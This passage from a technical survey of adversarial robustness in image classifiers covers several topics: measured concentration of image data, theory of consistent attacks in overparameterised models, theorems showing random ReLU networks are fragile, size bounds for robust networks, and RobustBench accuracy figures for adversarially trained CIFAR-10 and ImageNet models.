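Nobody has a perfect classifier for photographs, and error rates of one in millions cannot be reached on natural test images with ambiguous labels. It is still unclear whether photographs are concentrated enough for the known error rates to matter.

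### Measuring concentration in image data

To test this, researchers look for a region that contains a given share of the images but has as few other images as possible nearby. Any such region shows that an error rate of that size need not put more images at risk than those in or near the region, because a hypothetical classifier could be wrong inside it and correct everywhere else.

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for error regions suited to ℓ∞ attacks. They covered dense groups of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. Prescott and colleagues instead searched among half-spaces, starting from the directions in which the images vary most. The table gives the share of test images inside each region and, after the arrow, the share within the attack radius of that region.

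| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.21% → 9.92% | 1.27% → 1.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |

The half-space figures are lower in every row, so they are closer to the true minimum. Prescott and colleagues also tested both methods on Gaussian data for which the true minimum is known to be about 26%. The half-space search gave 26.4% and the box search gave 89.8%.

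An error region based on brightness, for example, can grow very little under attack. Suppose a model misclassifies the darkest 5% of photographs, and average brightness follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15. An attack of radius 8/255 can change average brightness by at most 0.031, so only 7.6% of photographs are in the error region or can be moved into it. Unlike inputs with equal variance in every direction, real photographs vary a lot in a few directions such as brightness.

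The same effect weakens the limit for ℓ2 attacks. For Gaussian data with unequal variances, the best half-space lies along the direction of greatest variance, so σ in the formula becomes the standard deviation in that direction. In the earlier example with 1,024 dimensions and variances proportional to 1/i, a 1% error permits a median distance of 85% of a typical input's length, compared with 7% when the variances are equal.

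### How far trained models fall short

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues compared their regions with the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. For a fair comparison, they looked for regions with about the same clean error as the networks.

| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Network: clean error → error under attack | Region: share → share within reach |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.20% → 10.70% | 1.35% → 8.28% |
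| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.70% → 52.96% | 14.22% → 29.21% |

On MNIST, they concluded that the network was nearly as robust as possible. The later half-space estimate contradicts this, because a region with a clean error of 1.25% puts only 1.75% of digits at risk at the same radius. On CIFAR-10, the gap was already large in the estimate that used boxes. Robust self-training later reduced the error under attack to 36.9%, still far above 6.28%.

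The gap also appears under ℓ2 attacks. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues found a region on MNIST that grows from 1.08% to 2.12% at a radius of 1.5. The best robust classifier they knew of had 1% clean error and 20% error under attack.

These comparisons assume that small perturbations don't change the true class, because the networks' figures treat the original labels as correct. Part of the MNIST gap may come from attacks that do change the class, like those of Tramèr and colleagues at a radius of 0.3.

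The estimates are good evidence against the claim that concentration alone makes today's classifiers vulnerable, but weaker evidence that someone can train a robust one, because both groups define their classifiers using the true labels. Both acknowledge that learning such a classifier from data may be much harder or even impossible.

### Classes in small regions

The weakness of the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues is its assumption of bounded density. Suppose a class is spread evenly over all 784-pixel images whose values lie between 0.25 and 0.75. The class fills a fraction 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the cube, so its density is about 10²³⁶. At that density, the theorem guarantees attacks only at radii above about 13, which is more than twice the typical distance of 5.7 between two random images from the class.

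In 2023, Pal, Sulam and Vidal turned this observation into a condition for robustness. According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the result is that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that nearly all of its inputs lie in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. The required rate depends on the attack radius. If the classes' regions are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist. The distances Yang and colleagues measured between images of different classes fit this separation requirement, at least for the images in the data sets they used.

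Concentrating each class in a small region does not protect a classifier that makes errors inside a class. Suppose two Gaussian classes have a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction, and their centres are 10 apart. A boundary halfway between them is 50 standard deviations from each centre, so it gives a classifier that is both accurate and robust. But if another classifier misclassifies 1% of one class, at least half of that class lies within 0.23 of an error. At the same error rate, narrower classes would bring those errors even closer, although they would also leave more room around the halfway boundary.

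Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real classes are localised by estimating class volumes in three image collections (vegetable seeds, food and generated images). They fitted a box to each class along its main directions of variation and wrote the box's volume as e^(−λd). The average λ for the seeds rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, and also rose for the other two collections.

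With volumes this small, Shafahi and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee at realistic radii. The exponent πε² would have to exceed λd to overcome the high density. Attacks in the study typically had a mean squared change of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ per pixel value, which makes πε² at most about 0.0003d.

The volume estimates are rough. Two of the collections have only 300 and 500 original images per class, and the researchers needed at least 30,000 altered copies per class to get a nonzero volume. The boxes may miss much of the variety in a real class. Even so, λ would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the guarantee to be useful.

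### Dimension or image content

Tanay and Griffin enlarged images of digits and found that, for a linear classifier, they were about as hard to attack as the originals, relative to their ℓ2 norm. Shafahi and colleagues extended this to all classifiers. They replaced each MNIST pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels, which multiplies an image's ℓ2 norm by b. They proved that every classifier on the original digits is vulnerable at an ℓ2 radius ε if and only if every classifier on the enlarged digits is vulnerable at bε.

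Ordinary networks nevertheless became much easier to fool on larger digits. Adversarially trained networks followed the theorem closely, and the perturbation radius they tolerated roughly doubled each time the image's side length doubled. In this case, the extra vulnerability came from ordinary training, and adversarial training removed it.

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable than networks trained on MNIST digits enlarged to about the same dimension, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the complexity of the images. They also suspect that the adversarially trained MNIST networks were near the fundamental limit, but the later concentration estimates make this unlikely.

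Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested images in which higher resolution added real detail instead of copied pixels. They reduced large photographs to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400, and trained 192 networks, using four architectures and four training or defence methods at each size. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had first classified correctly. The change needed became smaller as resolution rose, including for adversarially trained networks.

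A smaller change per pixel value does not imply a smaller ℓ2 radius. Going from 64 to 400 pixels per side multiplies the dimension by 39, so the radius shrinks only if the mean squared change falls by a factor of more than 39. Measured relative to the image, however, attacks did become easier, which does not happen in the theorem for copied pixels. The researchers leave open whether the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks causes this.

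### Errors on noisy images

Adding Gaussian noise to a photograph produces a Gaussian distribution of images, even though natural photographs do not follow one. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to apply the isoperimetric inequality to real networks. They assumed that the noise leaves the true label unchanged and counted any other label the network gave as an error.

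If a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 per pixel value, at least half of the copies lie within a distance of 0.23 of a misclassified image. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the noise moves the image by about 5.5. An attacker can therefore fool the network on a typical noisy copy by moving it less than a twentieth of that distance.

The inequality concerns the noisy copies, so it does not limit the distance from the clean image to an error. Ford and colleagues compared that distance with the one in a linear model, where the error rate in noise determines the distance exactly. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most networks had errors about as far from clean images as the linear formula predicts. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network differed most from the formula, with errors farther away than predicted.

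They then compared five networks with the isoperimetric limit by attacking 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. The median distances to an error were already close to the largest that the networks' error rates in noise allow. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased these distances mainly by reducing errors in noise, and only a little by improving the shape of the error region.

This fits with the low concentration of natural images. On natural CIFAR-10 images, a classifier with 5% error need not be very vulnerable. On noisy copies, whose distribution is concentrated, the networks make too many errors to be robust. Even a network trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images, with 99.9% training accuracy, classified only 77.5% of test images correctly at a noise level of 0.15. If 22.5% of an image's noisy copies are misclassified, half of the copies lie within 0.11 of an error, while the noise moves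 the image by about 8.3.

Better robustness on these copies therefore requires fewer errors in noise, whatever the training method. The connection is weaker for clean images. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues became more robust to small perturbations without making fewer errors in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

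A network that makes fewer errors in noise can make more errors under other label-preserving changes. Ford and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on blur, fog, altered contrast and other common corruptions. Adversarial training improved the overall result and helped most with blur, but it lowered accuracy under the most severe change in contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%.

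## Larger models and neural networks

The exact formulas for consistent attacks apply to a linear classifier that takes the same d coordinates as the true rule and has one weight for each. Neural networks usually have far more parameters than the task needs. The extra parameters could help a model match the target more closely, or they could make the model easier to attack.

### A model with hidden dimensions

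To study model size on its own, Vilucchio and colleagues use a latent-variable model. The label depends on a vector z of d hidden Gaussian coordinates, each with variance 1/d, through a linear target with weights w⋆. The learner never sees z. It sees p features,

x = Fz + u,

where F is a fixed matrix and u is Gaussian noise with variance 1/p in each feature. The learner fits a linear classifier with p weights, θ̂, and the model is overparameterised when p is larger than d.

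In their main version, for p ≥ d, F copies each hidden coordinate into one feature, and the other p − d features contain only noise. Increasing p adds more of these noise features, which the model can use to fit the training set by accident. It also makes the copies cleaner, because the noise has a total length of about 1 regardless of how many features it is spread over. The noise variance in a copied coordinate equals the signal variance at p = d and is a sixteenth of it at p = 16d.

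The set-up is relevant to neural networks because, in the high-dimensional limit, fitting such a model is equivalent to training only the last layer of a two-layer network whose first layer has random, frozen weights. The number of features p then corresponds to the number of hidden units.

The attacker changes z by δ, the features change by Fδ, and the noise stays as it was. The attack is consistent if ⟨w⋆, δ⟩ = 0. Since the model's score changes by ⟨θ̂, Fδ⟩ = ⟨Fᵀθ̂, δ⟩, the vector Fᵀθ̂ takes the place of ŵ in the linear existence condition. A consistent attack exists exactly when

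εD ≥ |⟨θ̂, Fz + u⟩|,

where D is the dual-norm distance from Fᵀθ̂ to the line through w⋆. For Gaussian z and u, this happens with probability

2Φ(εD / √(‖Fᵀθ̂‖₂²/d + ‖θ̂‖₂²/p)) − 1.

### Weights the attacker cannot reach

The model's weights on the p − d noise features increase the denominator but do not contribute to D, because no change in z affects those features. Vilucchio and colleagues conclude that an overparameterised model can lower the probability of a consistent attack in two ways, by aligning better with the target or by putting most of its weight on features the attacker cannot reach. They relate the second way to benign overfitting, where a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts well on new inputs.

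The formula shows that the second way has a drawback. Suppose p = 2d, the attack is an ℓ2 attack with ε√d = 1, and the reachable weights have length 1 and an alignment of 0.9 with the target.

| Length of unreachable weights | Inputs with a consistent attack | Clean error | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 24% | 16% | 40% |
| 1 | 24% | 28% | 13% | 41% |
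| 3 | 14% | 38% | 7% | 45% |
| 10 | 5% | 46% | 2% | 48% |

Noise from the unreachable features pushes scores away from zero in random directions, which widens the margins of both right and wrong answers. Few inputs are exposed in the last row, but the model is close to guessing. Unreachable weights are more useful during training, when they can fit the peculiarities of individual examples so that the reachable weights don't have to.

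### Model size under tuned robust training

Vilucchio and colleagues derive exact equations for adversarial training in this model when n, d and p grow in fixed proportion. They train against ℓ∞ perturbations, jointly tune the training radius and ridge penalty for each setting, and check the predicted curves against simulations at d = 500. Over the range of p/n they tested, the consistent boundary error rises slightly with model size, while the consistent robust error falls, and falls faster with more data.

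More data lowers every reported error. But the curves for different model sizes cross, so the best size depends on the amount of data.

A simple case shows how the two errors can move in opposite directions. With a strong ridge penalty, the trained weights approach the plain average of yx over the training set, for which one can calculate the errors directly. These are the results for n = 2d and an ℓ2 attack with ε√d = 1:

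| Features per hidden dimension, p/d | Clean error | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 23.2% | 58.7% |
| 2 | 31.9% | 25.1% | 57.1% |
| 4 | 28.8% | 27.1% | 56.0% |
| 16 | 25.0% | 29.9% | 54.9% |
| no limit | 23.1% | 31.4% | 54.5% |

With more features, the copies are cleaner, so the model classifies more inputs correctly before any attack. But its scores are also less noisy, so more of those inputs lie close enough to the boundary for a consistent attack to succeed. The gain in clean accuracy is larger than the increase in vulnerable inputs, so the total error falls.

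The abstract of the 2025 preprint states without qualification that vulnerability to label-preserving perturbations grows as models become more overparameterised. This is true of the boundary error, which counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. The same curves support the opposite conclusion for the total number of wrong answers under attack.

### The limit of very many features

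The 2026 version adds a theorem in which both trends eventually reverse for a noiseless target, the logistic loss and ℓ2 attacks, as p/n grows without limit and n/d stays fixed. As the model grows, the consistent robust error eventually rises toward Φ(ε̃), where ε̃ is the rescaled attack radius, and the consistent boundary error eventually falls toward Φ(ε̃) − 1/2. At ε̃ = 1, these limits are 84% and 34%.

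There is reason to doubt this result. The two limits differ by one half, and that difference is the clean error, so the theorem implies that a model with enough features does no better than guessing. But the copies of the hidden coordinates keep getting less noisy as p grows, and the clean error of the plain average settles at 23%. A strong but fixed ridge penalty brings logistic training close to that average at every p, so logistic training should not end up guessing either.

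The mismatch seems to come from a step in the proof where the model's overlap with the target, m, shrinks like √(d/p), but the limiting formula for the model's squared length still contains a term from that overlap that does not shrink. Simulations at very large p would show whether the trends reverse there. Until then, the trends over the tested range are better supported than their reversal.

### A ReLU network and two image sets

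Vilucchio and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same kind of data with a small neural network that had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units. The data had 1,000 hidden coordinates, 1,000 to 16,000 features, and two, three or four training examples per hidden coordinate. They attacked the network using projected gradient descent on z with an ℓ2 radius of 0.05, about 1.6 times the typical distance to the true boundary. After each of the 50 steps, they removed any component that would change the target's score, so every attack was consistent.

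Averaged over ten random seeds, the boundary error and the standard robust error rose with p, while the consistent robust error fell, so the pattern persisted with a curved boundary. The network was trained without adversarial examples, so the experiment does not test adversarial training. The hidden layer always had 256 units, so "larger" here refers to the number of input features.

The image experiments did use adversarial training, with ℓ∞ perturbations and a linear model. One data set had MNIST zeros and ones, and the other had sandals and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST. Vilucchio and colleagues turned each image into 784 random Fourier features, the cosines and sines of random weighted sums of its pixels. They fitted a linear classifier to these features and used its predictions as the true labels, so they knew the target exactly. They then trained a second model on noisy features,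 as in the latent-variable model.

The boundary error again rose with p on both data sets. The consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the number of training examples per dimension, so the benefit of a larger model is less reliable than the increase in boundary error.

In these experiments, an attack counted as consistent if it left the fitted linear rule's score unchanged, regardless of what a person would see. The attacks changed the Fourier features directly, so the result need not correspond to any actual image. The experiments therefore test whether the theory holds for non-Gaussian inputs more than they test image classifiers.

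### Random networks are fragile almost everywhere

For neural networks in general, nobody has a condition for when attacks exist that is as exact as the one for linear models. But researchers have proved that small attacks exist at almost every input to networks with random weights.

Adversarial perturbations should have length about ‖x‖/√d, because that is the typical distance from an input x to the boundary of a linear classifier with random weights, as in the Gaussian model. This is 3.6% of the input's length at d = 784 and 0.26% at d = 150,528. Daniely and Mehalel point out that a random linear classifier almost always requires a perturbation of at least this order, so no general theorem could guarantee that much smaller ones suffice.

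Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that ReLU networks of constant depth are about as fragile if every layer is much narrower than the one before. Scale the input to length √d and the weights so that signals keep a typical size of 1. The argument then has three steps:

1. The network's output on x is at most about √(ln d) in size.
2. Within a distance of order √(ln d) from x, most of the units that were clearly active stay active. Each layer maps many dimensions to few, and a random matrix of this shape still reaches every output direction after most of its columns are gone. So the gradient cannot vanish, and its length stays above some constant.
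3. Following the gradient over that distance changes the output by more than its own size, and the sign flips.

The attack's size relative to the input's length is of order √(ln d/d), or about 0.9% at d = 150,528 if the constant is 1. Attackers find such perturbations easily because, as the proof shows, following the gradient is enough.

Later theorems removed most of the restrictions on width. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved the result for two-layer ReLU networks of general shape. Bartlett and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended it to any constant depth, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. They showed that a random ReLU network is very close to linear in a fairly large ball around the input, so a single gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. This proves, for random weights,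 the explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave in 2014. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, dropped the width condition.

### A proof by rotation

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) gives a much shorter argument that does not need the network to be nearly linear. If the first layer has random weights whose distribution is unchanged by rotation, as Gaussian weights do, then feeding a fixed input to the random network is equivalent to feeding a randomly rotated input to a fixed network.

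Suppose also that all activations are odd functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent. Negating the input then negates the output. In an even number of dimensions, negation is a rotation, so the network's output is positive on half of all rotated inputs and negative on the other half. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations, like the earlier one for Gaussian inputs, then implies that almost every rotated input is close to another whose output has the opposite sign.

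For a fully connected first layer, the theorem gives an attack of length τ‖x‖/√(d − 2) with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32). To cover 95% of networks, τ must be about 10.9, so at d = 150,528 the guaranteed attack is 2.8% of the input's length. The figure for a random linear classifier is 0.5%, so the theorem's constant is loose, but its scaling with dimension is right.

The later layers can take any form, including any width and depth, as long as their activations are odd and they are chosen independently of the first layer. The second condition excludes training, even of the last layer alone, because a trained last layer depends on the frozen weights before it.

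With ReLU activations, Daniely's result requires constant depth and random weights in every layer, and the bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. For convolutional networks, d in his formula is the number of values at each position of the input rather than in the whole input. A colour photograph has only three values per pixel, which is too few for the bound to be meaningful. The single-step theorem of Daniely and Mehalel, described earlier, recovers the full ‖x‖/√d for these networks, but it also requires layers that do not widen too quickly. Its proof gives a method for finding the attack, which Daniely's proof does not.

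### Whether attacks on random networks are consistent

All of these theorems concern a change in the network's answer, without reference to a true rule. However, Daniely and Schacham stress that their result holds for any input distribution, including those on which some other classifier is robust. They consider this the interesting case because people evidently classify photographs without falling for such attacks.

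For a linear target, attacks on a random network are already nearly consistent. The network's gradient is unrelated to the target's weights, so in high dimension the two are almost perpendicular. A step of length ‖x‖/√d along the gradient therefore changes the target's score by about 1/√d of the score's typical size, or 0.26% at d = 150,528. Where the network is close to linear, the attacker can remove the step's small component along the target's weights with almost no loss of effect on the network. The linear formula gives the same result at an alignment of zero, where sin θ is 1 and requiring consistency does not weaken the attack.

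But a network with random weights is also wrong half the time, so about half of these attacks correct a mistake. The theorems describe networks at the start of training, and the defender hopes that training will improve them.

Daniely and Schacham's proof covers every network, trained or not, whose weight matrices have bounded norms and still reach every output direction after losing many columns, as long as the output on x is no larger than is typical for random weights. A robust network must break at least one of these conditions. For example, it could give natural inputs scores that are large compared with its gradient, which training on worst-case perturbations rewards.

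Another experiment used networks with two to eight layers, trained to separate even from odd MNIST digits. With images scaled to length 28, gradient descent found successful attacks a few units away from most of the 1,000 digits tested. So training had not moved the boundary far from most digits. The experiment was small and did not test adversarial training.

### When ordinary training chooses a fragile network

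Ordinary training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) describes settings where this happens with two-layer ReLU networks. The training inputs in these settings are nearly perpendicular to one another, as random high-dimensional vectors are if there are not too many of them.

A two-layer network can withstand much larger perturbations than a linear model when the training inputs are exactly perpendicular. Suppose there are 100 such inputs, each of length √784 = 28, with half in each class. A linear boundary between the classes can be at most √(784/100) = 2.8 from the nearest input. A two-layer network can have one hidden unit per training example, with a threshold that makes the unit active only when the input resembles that example. No perturbation shorter than 14 then changes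 the network's classification of any training input.

Once ordinary training separates the data, gradient descent tends toward networks that achieve a given margin in the score with small weights. This favors one unit per class, shared by all 50 of its examples, over the network of 100 separate units with thresholds, which needs far more total weight. But a shared unit responds to all the examples in its class, so small pushes toward many of them add up. Vardi and colleagues prove that when both classes are well represented, every network satisfying the optimality conditions for a small-weight solution has attacks of size order √(d/n). The same attack direction works for many inputs.

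In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) study new inputs drawn from clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. Trained two-layer networks classify these inputs accurately but are highly vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Adding hidden units does not make them more robust, even though robust networks exist for the same data.

These attacks preserve the label if an input belongs to the class of its nearest cluster, because the perturbation is much shorter than the distance between clusters. Neither theorem defines the target's score, so we can't tell from them whether the attacks preserve it.

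Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found a case where the attacks are clearly consistent, because the data lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace and the attacks are perpendicular to it. MNIST has a simple version of this, since the corner pixels of its images are always black. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so ordinary training leaves the weights on those pixels at their random starting values unless a penalty shrinks them. An attacker can then change the corner pixels without altering the digit, and the score of any target that ignores those pixels stays the same.

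Adversarial training can repair this fault because the attack puts nonzero values in the corners during training, so the weights there get updated. It can also rule out the shared units in the perpendicular example. At a training radius of 10, a network that acts like a linear boundary cannot fit all the perturbed examples, because no linear boundary stays more than 2.8 from every original example. The network with thresholds can fit them all. It therefore has the lower worst-case loss, but this does not show that gradient steps will find it.

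### Proofs that adversarial training learns robust features

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) follows a two-layer convolutional network with a smoothed ReLU through training on inputs made of patches. Each class has robust features, which are strong enough to survive the attack but appear in few patches, and non-robust features, which are weak and appear in many.

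Ordinary gradient descent mostly learns the non-robust features. The network applies the same filters to every patch, so a feature that appears in many patches contributes to a filter's gradient many times in each update. Suppose one patch has a robust feature of strength 1 and 100 patches have a non-robust feature of strength 0.1. If the activation were linear, the non-robust feature's total contribution would be ten times as large. An attacker who can subtract 0.1 from every patch can then erase the feature the network mostly relies on.

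Adversarial training makes that subtraction as the network learns. The push toward the non-robust feature drops to zero, while the push toward the robust one drops only from 1 to 0.9. Li and Li prove that, in their setting, training on attacks found by gradient ascent strengthens the robust features, suppresses the non-robust ones, and makes the network more robust. Their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN support this account.

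The theorem is the most direct theoretical support for adversarial training in a non-linear network, because it covers the procedure people use rather than an ideal minimum. It assumes structured data with separate strong and weak features, and an attack radius between their strengths.

As in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, whether the attacks are consistent depends on whether the weak features are part of the true rule. If they are not, the proof covers label-preserving attacks along those features. Either way, the proof does not imply that all attacks that keep the target's score disappear.

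### How large a robust network must be

Even if training works perfectly, a network may be too small to be robust. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gives a lower bound on a model's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change per unit of distance. Suppose a model has N parameters of reasonable size and fits n noisy labels clearly better than the true function does. For concentrated d-dimensional inputs of length about 1, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(nd/N), up to logarithmic factors.

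The bound follows from a counting argument. By concentration of measure, a function with Lipschitz constant L is almost constant on such inputs, so the chance that a given function matches the noise in n labels is only about e^(−nd/L²). A model with N parameters can represent roughly e^N distinct functions. For one of them to match the noise, N must be at least about nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(nd/N).

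A model that fits the noise and still changes slowly everywhere therefore needs about nd parameters, d times as many as it needs just to fit the labels. nd is 47 million for the 60,000 MNIST training images and about 190 billion for the 1.28 million ImageNet training images at 224 by 224 pixels. Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so the model probably needs fewer parameters than this.

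The law gives only a necessary condition. Large random networks are fragile, and extra features raised the boundary error in the latent-variable model, so size alone does not make a model smooth. The bound also does not apply to a model that does not fit the noise in its training labels. It concerns the point where the model's output changes most steeply, which may be far from most inputs, so it does not guarantee an attack on a typical input, whether consistent or not. However, where a steep change comes from fitting noise, the true function may hardly change.

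In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning Is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) instead study robustness on new inputs. They assume the classes are far enough apart that no allowed perturbation moves an input from one class to another, so the attacks preserve the label. A ReLU network with roughly nd parameters can then be robust on its whole training set, but in the worst case, the number of parameters it needs to be robust on new inputs may grow exponentially with d, even when a linear classifier separates the clean data perfectly.

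An example shows how both can be true. Each corner of a d-dimensional cube has an arbitrary label, and one extra coordinate is +0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other. A linear classifier that uses only the extra coordinate makes no mistakes. An attacker with a radius of 0.1 can erase that coordinate but cannot move an input from one corner of the cube to another, so a robust classifier must encode the label of every corner. At d = 30 there are about a billion corners, and arbitrary labels have no shorter description than the full list. As in Nakkiran's example with bits, the right defence is to ignore the extra coordinate, but here the remaining rule is too large to store.

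Photographs are unlikely to be labeled like the corners of a cube. Li, Jin and colleagues show that if the data lie on a curved surface with k intrinsic dimensions, a network whose size is exponential in k rather than d is enough, though some exponential growth in k is unavoidable in the worst case. The number of pixels then matters less than the number of ways images of a class vary, which for photographs is much smaller but not known precisely.

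## What adversarially trained image classifiers achieve

Researchers measure how well adversarial training works on photographs by attacking trained networks and counting how many images the networks still classify correctly, because the theory does not determine this. The main public record of the results is RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests each network with AutoAttack at one standard radius and lowers the network's score if someone finds a more effective attack.

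### Accuracy at the standard radii

The standard ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Under attacks within that radius, the network that Mądry and colleagues presented in 2018 classifies 44.04% of the test images correctly. The network that led the leaderboard in April 2026, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), reaches 73.71%. Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), based on their own run of AutoAttack. The other rows in the table below come from the April 2026 leaderboard.

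| Training | Year | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| With extra unlabelled images | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| With 100 million generated images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| With 50 million better generated images | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
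| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Accuracy under attack rose by about 30 points in seven years, and clean accuracy rose too. The newer networks avoid part of the trade-off between the two because they train on far more images. Accuracy under attack is much lower on harder data sets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of similar small photographs, Wu and colleagues reach 44.07% at the same radius.

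For ImageNet, the standard radius is 4/255. The best leaderboard entry listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% accuracy under attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters, trained on about a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the computation, the network was trained first on images of 112 by 112 pixels with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. Because the web images have no class labels, the training attack is designed to break the match between an image and its caption.

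Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture and found an average gap of 8.5 points. For the 41 CIFAR-10 networks with an exact counterpart, the average gap was 7.9 points. The ordinary networks' accuracies come from published tables rather than matched training runs. Some of the ordinary ImageNet networks were trained with an older recipe, so a modern recipe could widen the gap.

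### Attacks outside the training ball

If no perturbation within radius 8/255 changes a network's prediction on an image, no perturbation within a smaller radius does either, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger. AutoAttack results therefore suggest that the leading CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at any radius below 8/255 is between 73.71% and 93.68%.

The training is not designed to protect against perturbations larger than 8/255, and every classifier fails at a large enough radius. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. The network assigns all these squares the same class, and each of the ten classes makes up a tenth of the test set, so accuracy can be at most 10%. These attacks are not consistent, because a grey square no longer shows the original object. At 12/255 or 16/255, however, many perturbations may still leave the object recognisable, and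 a score at 8/255 does not measure how the network handles them.

An attacker can also leave the training ball by switching norms. Wang and colleagues trained their network only against ℓ∞ perturbations but tested it at an ℓ2 radius of 2 and an ℓ1 radius of 75, where it beat the previous best results for ℓ∞-trained networks by 14.2 and 12.9 points. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, had already found that small changes to the architecture and training scheme improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, and improved it even more against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks unseen in training.

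Some transfer is to be expected because the ℓ∞ ball overlaps the others, so training against ℓ∞ perturbations covers the diffuse attacks in those balls but not the concentrated ones. An attacker who spreads an ℓ2 budget of 2 evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-pixel image changes each by about 1.3/255, well inside the trained limit of 4/255. The same budget also lets the attacker switch four values from black to white, which far exceeds that limit. The ℓ1 budget allows 75 such switches.

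A second reason, in a linear model, is that training against ℓ∞ attacks keeps the ℓ1 norm of the weights (the dual of the ℓ∞ norm) small. The ℓ2 norm can never exceed the ℓ1 norm, so this also limits how much an ℓ2 attack can change the model's output. Training against ℓ2 attacks protects much less against ℓ∞ attacks, because the ℓ1 norm can be √d times the ℓ2 norm.

### Robust overfitting and generated images

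Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that after a certain point in adversarial training, accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls. They found this robust overfitting on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Ordinary deep networks, by contrast, can usually train for as long as compute allows without losing accuracy on new images.

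The simplest remedy is early stopping. The researcher sets some training images aside, attacks them after every pass through the data, and keeps the version of the network that classifies them most accurately under attack. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping alone matched the gains of almost every recent improvement to adversarial training. On the leaderboard, their network classifies 53.42% of images correctly under attack, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network, although theirs is twice as wide. No other remedy they tried, including regularisation and data augmentation, did significantly better on its own.

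Since then, researchers have addressed the cause more directly by giving the network too many images to memorise. They generate these images with a diffusion model, which starts from random pixels and gradually removes noise. The leaderboard does not count the images as extra data, because the diffusion model is trained on the CIFAR-10 training set.

Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images while keeping training length fixed. They measured accuracy under a 40-step gradient attack, which is somewhat weaker than AutoAttack.

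| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

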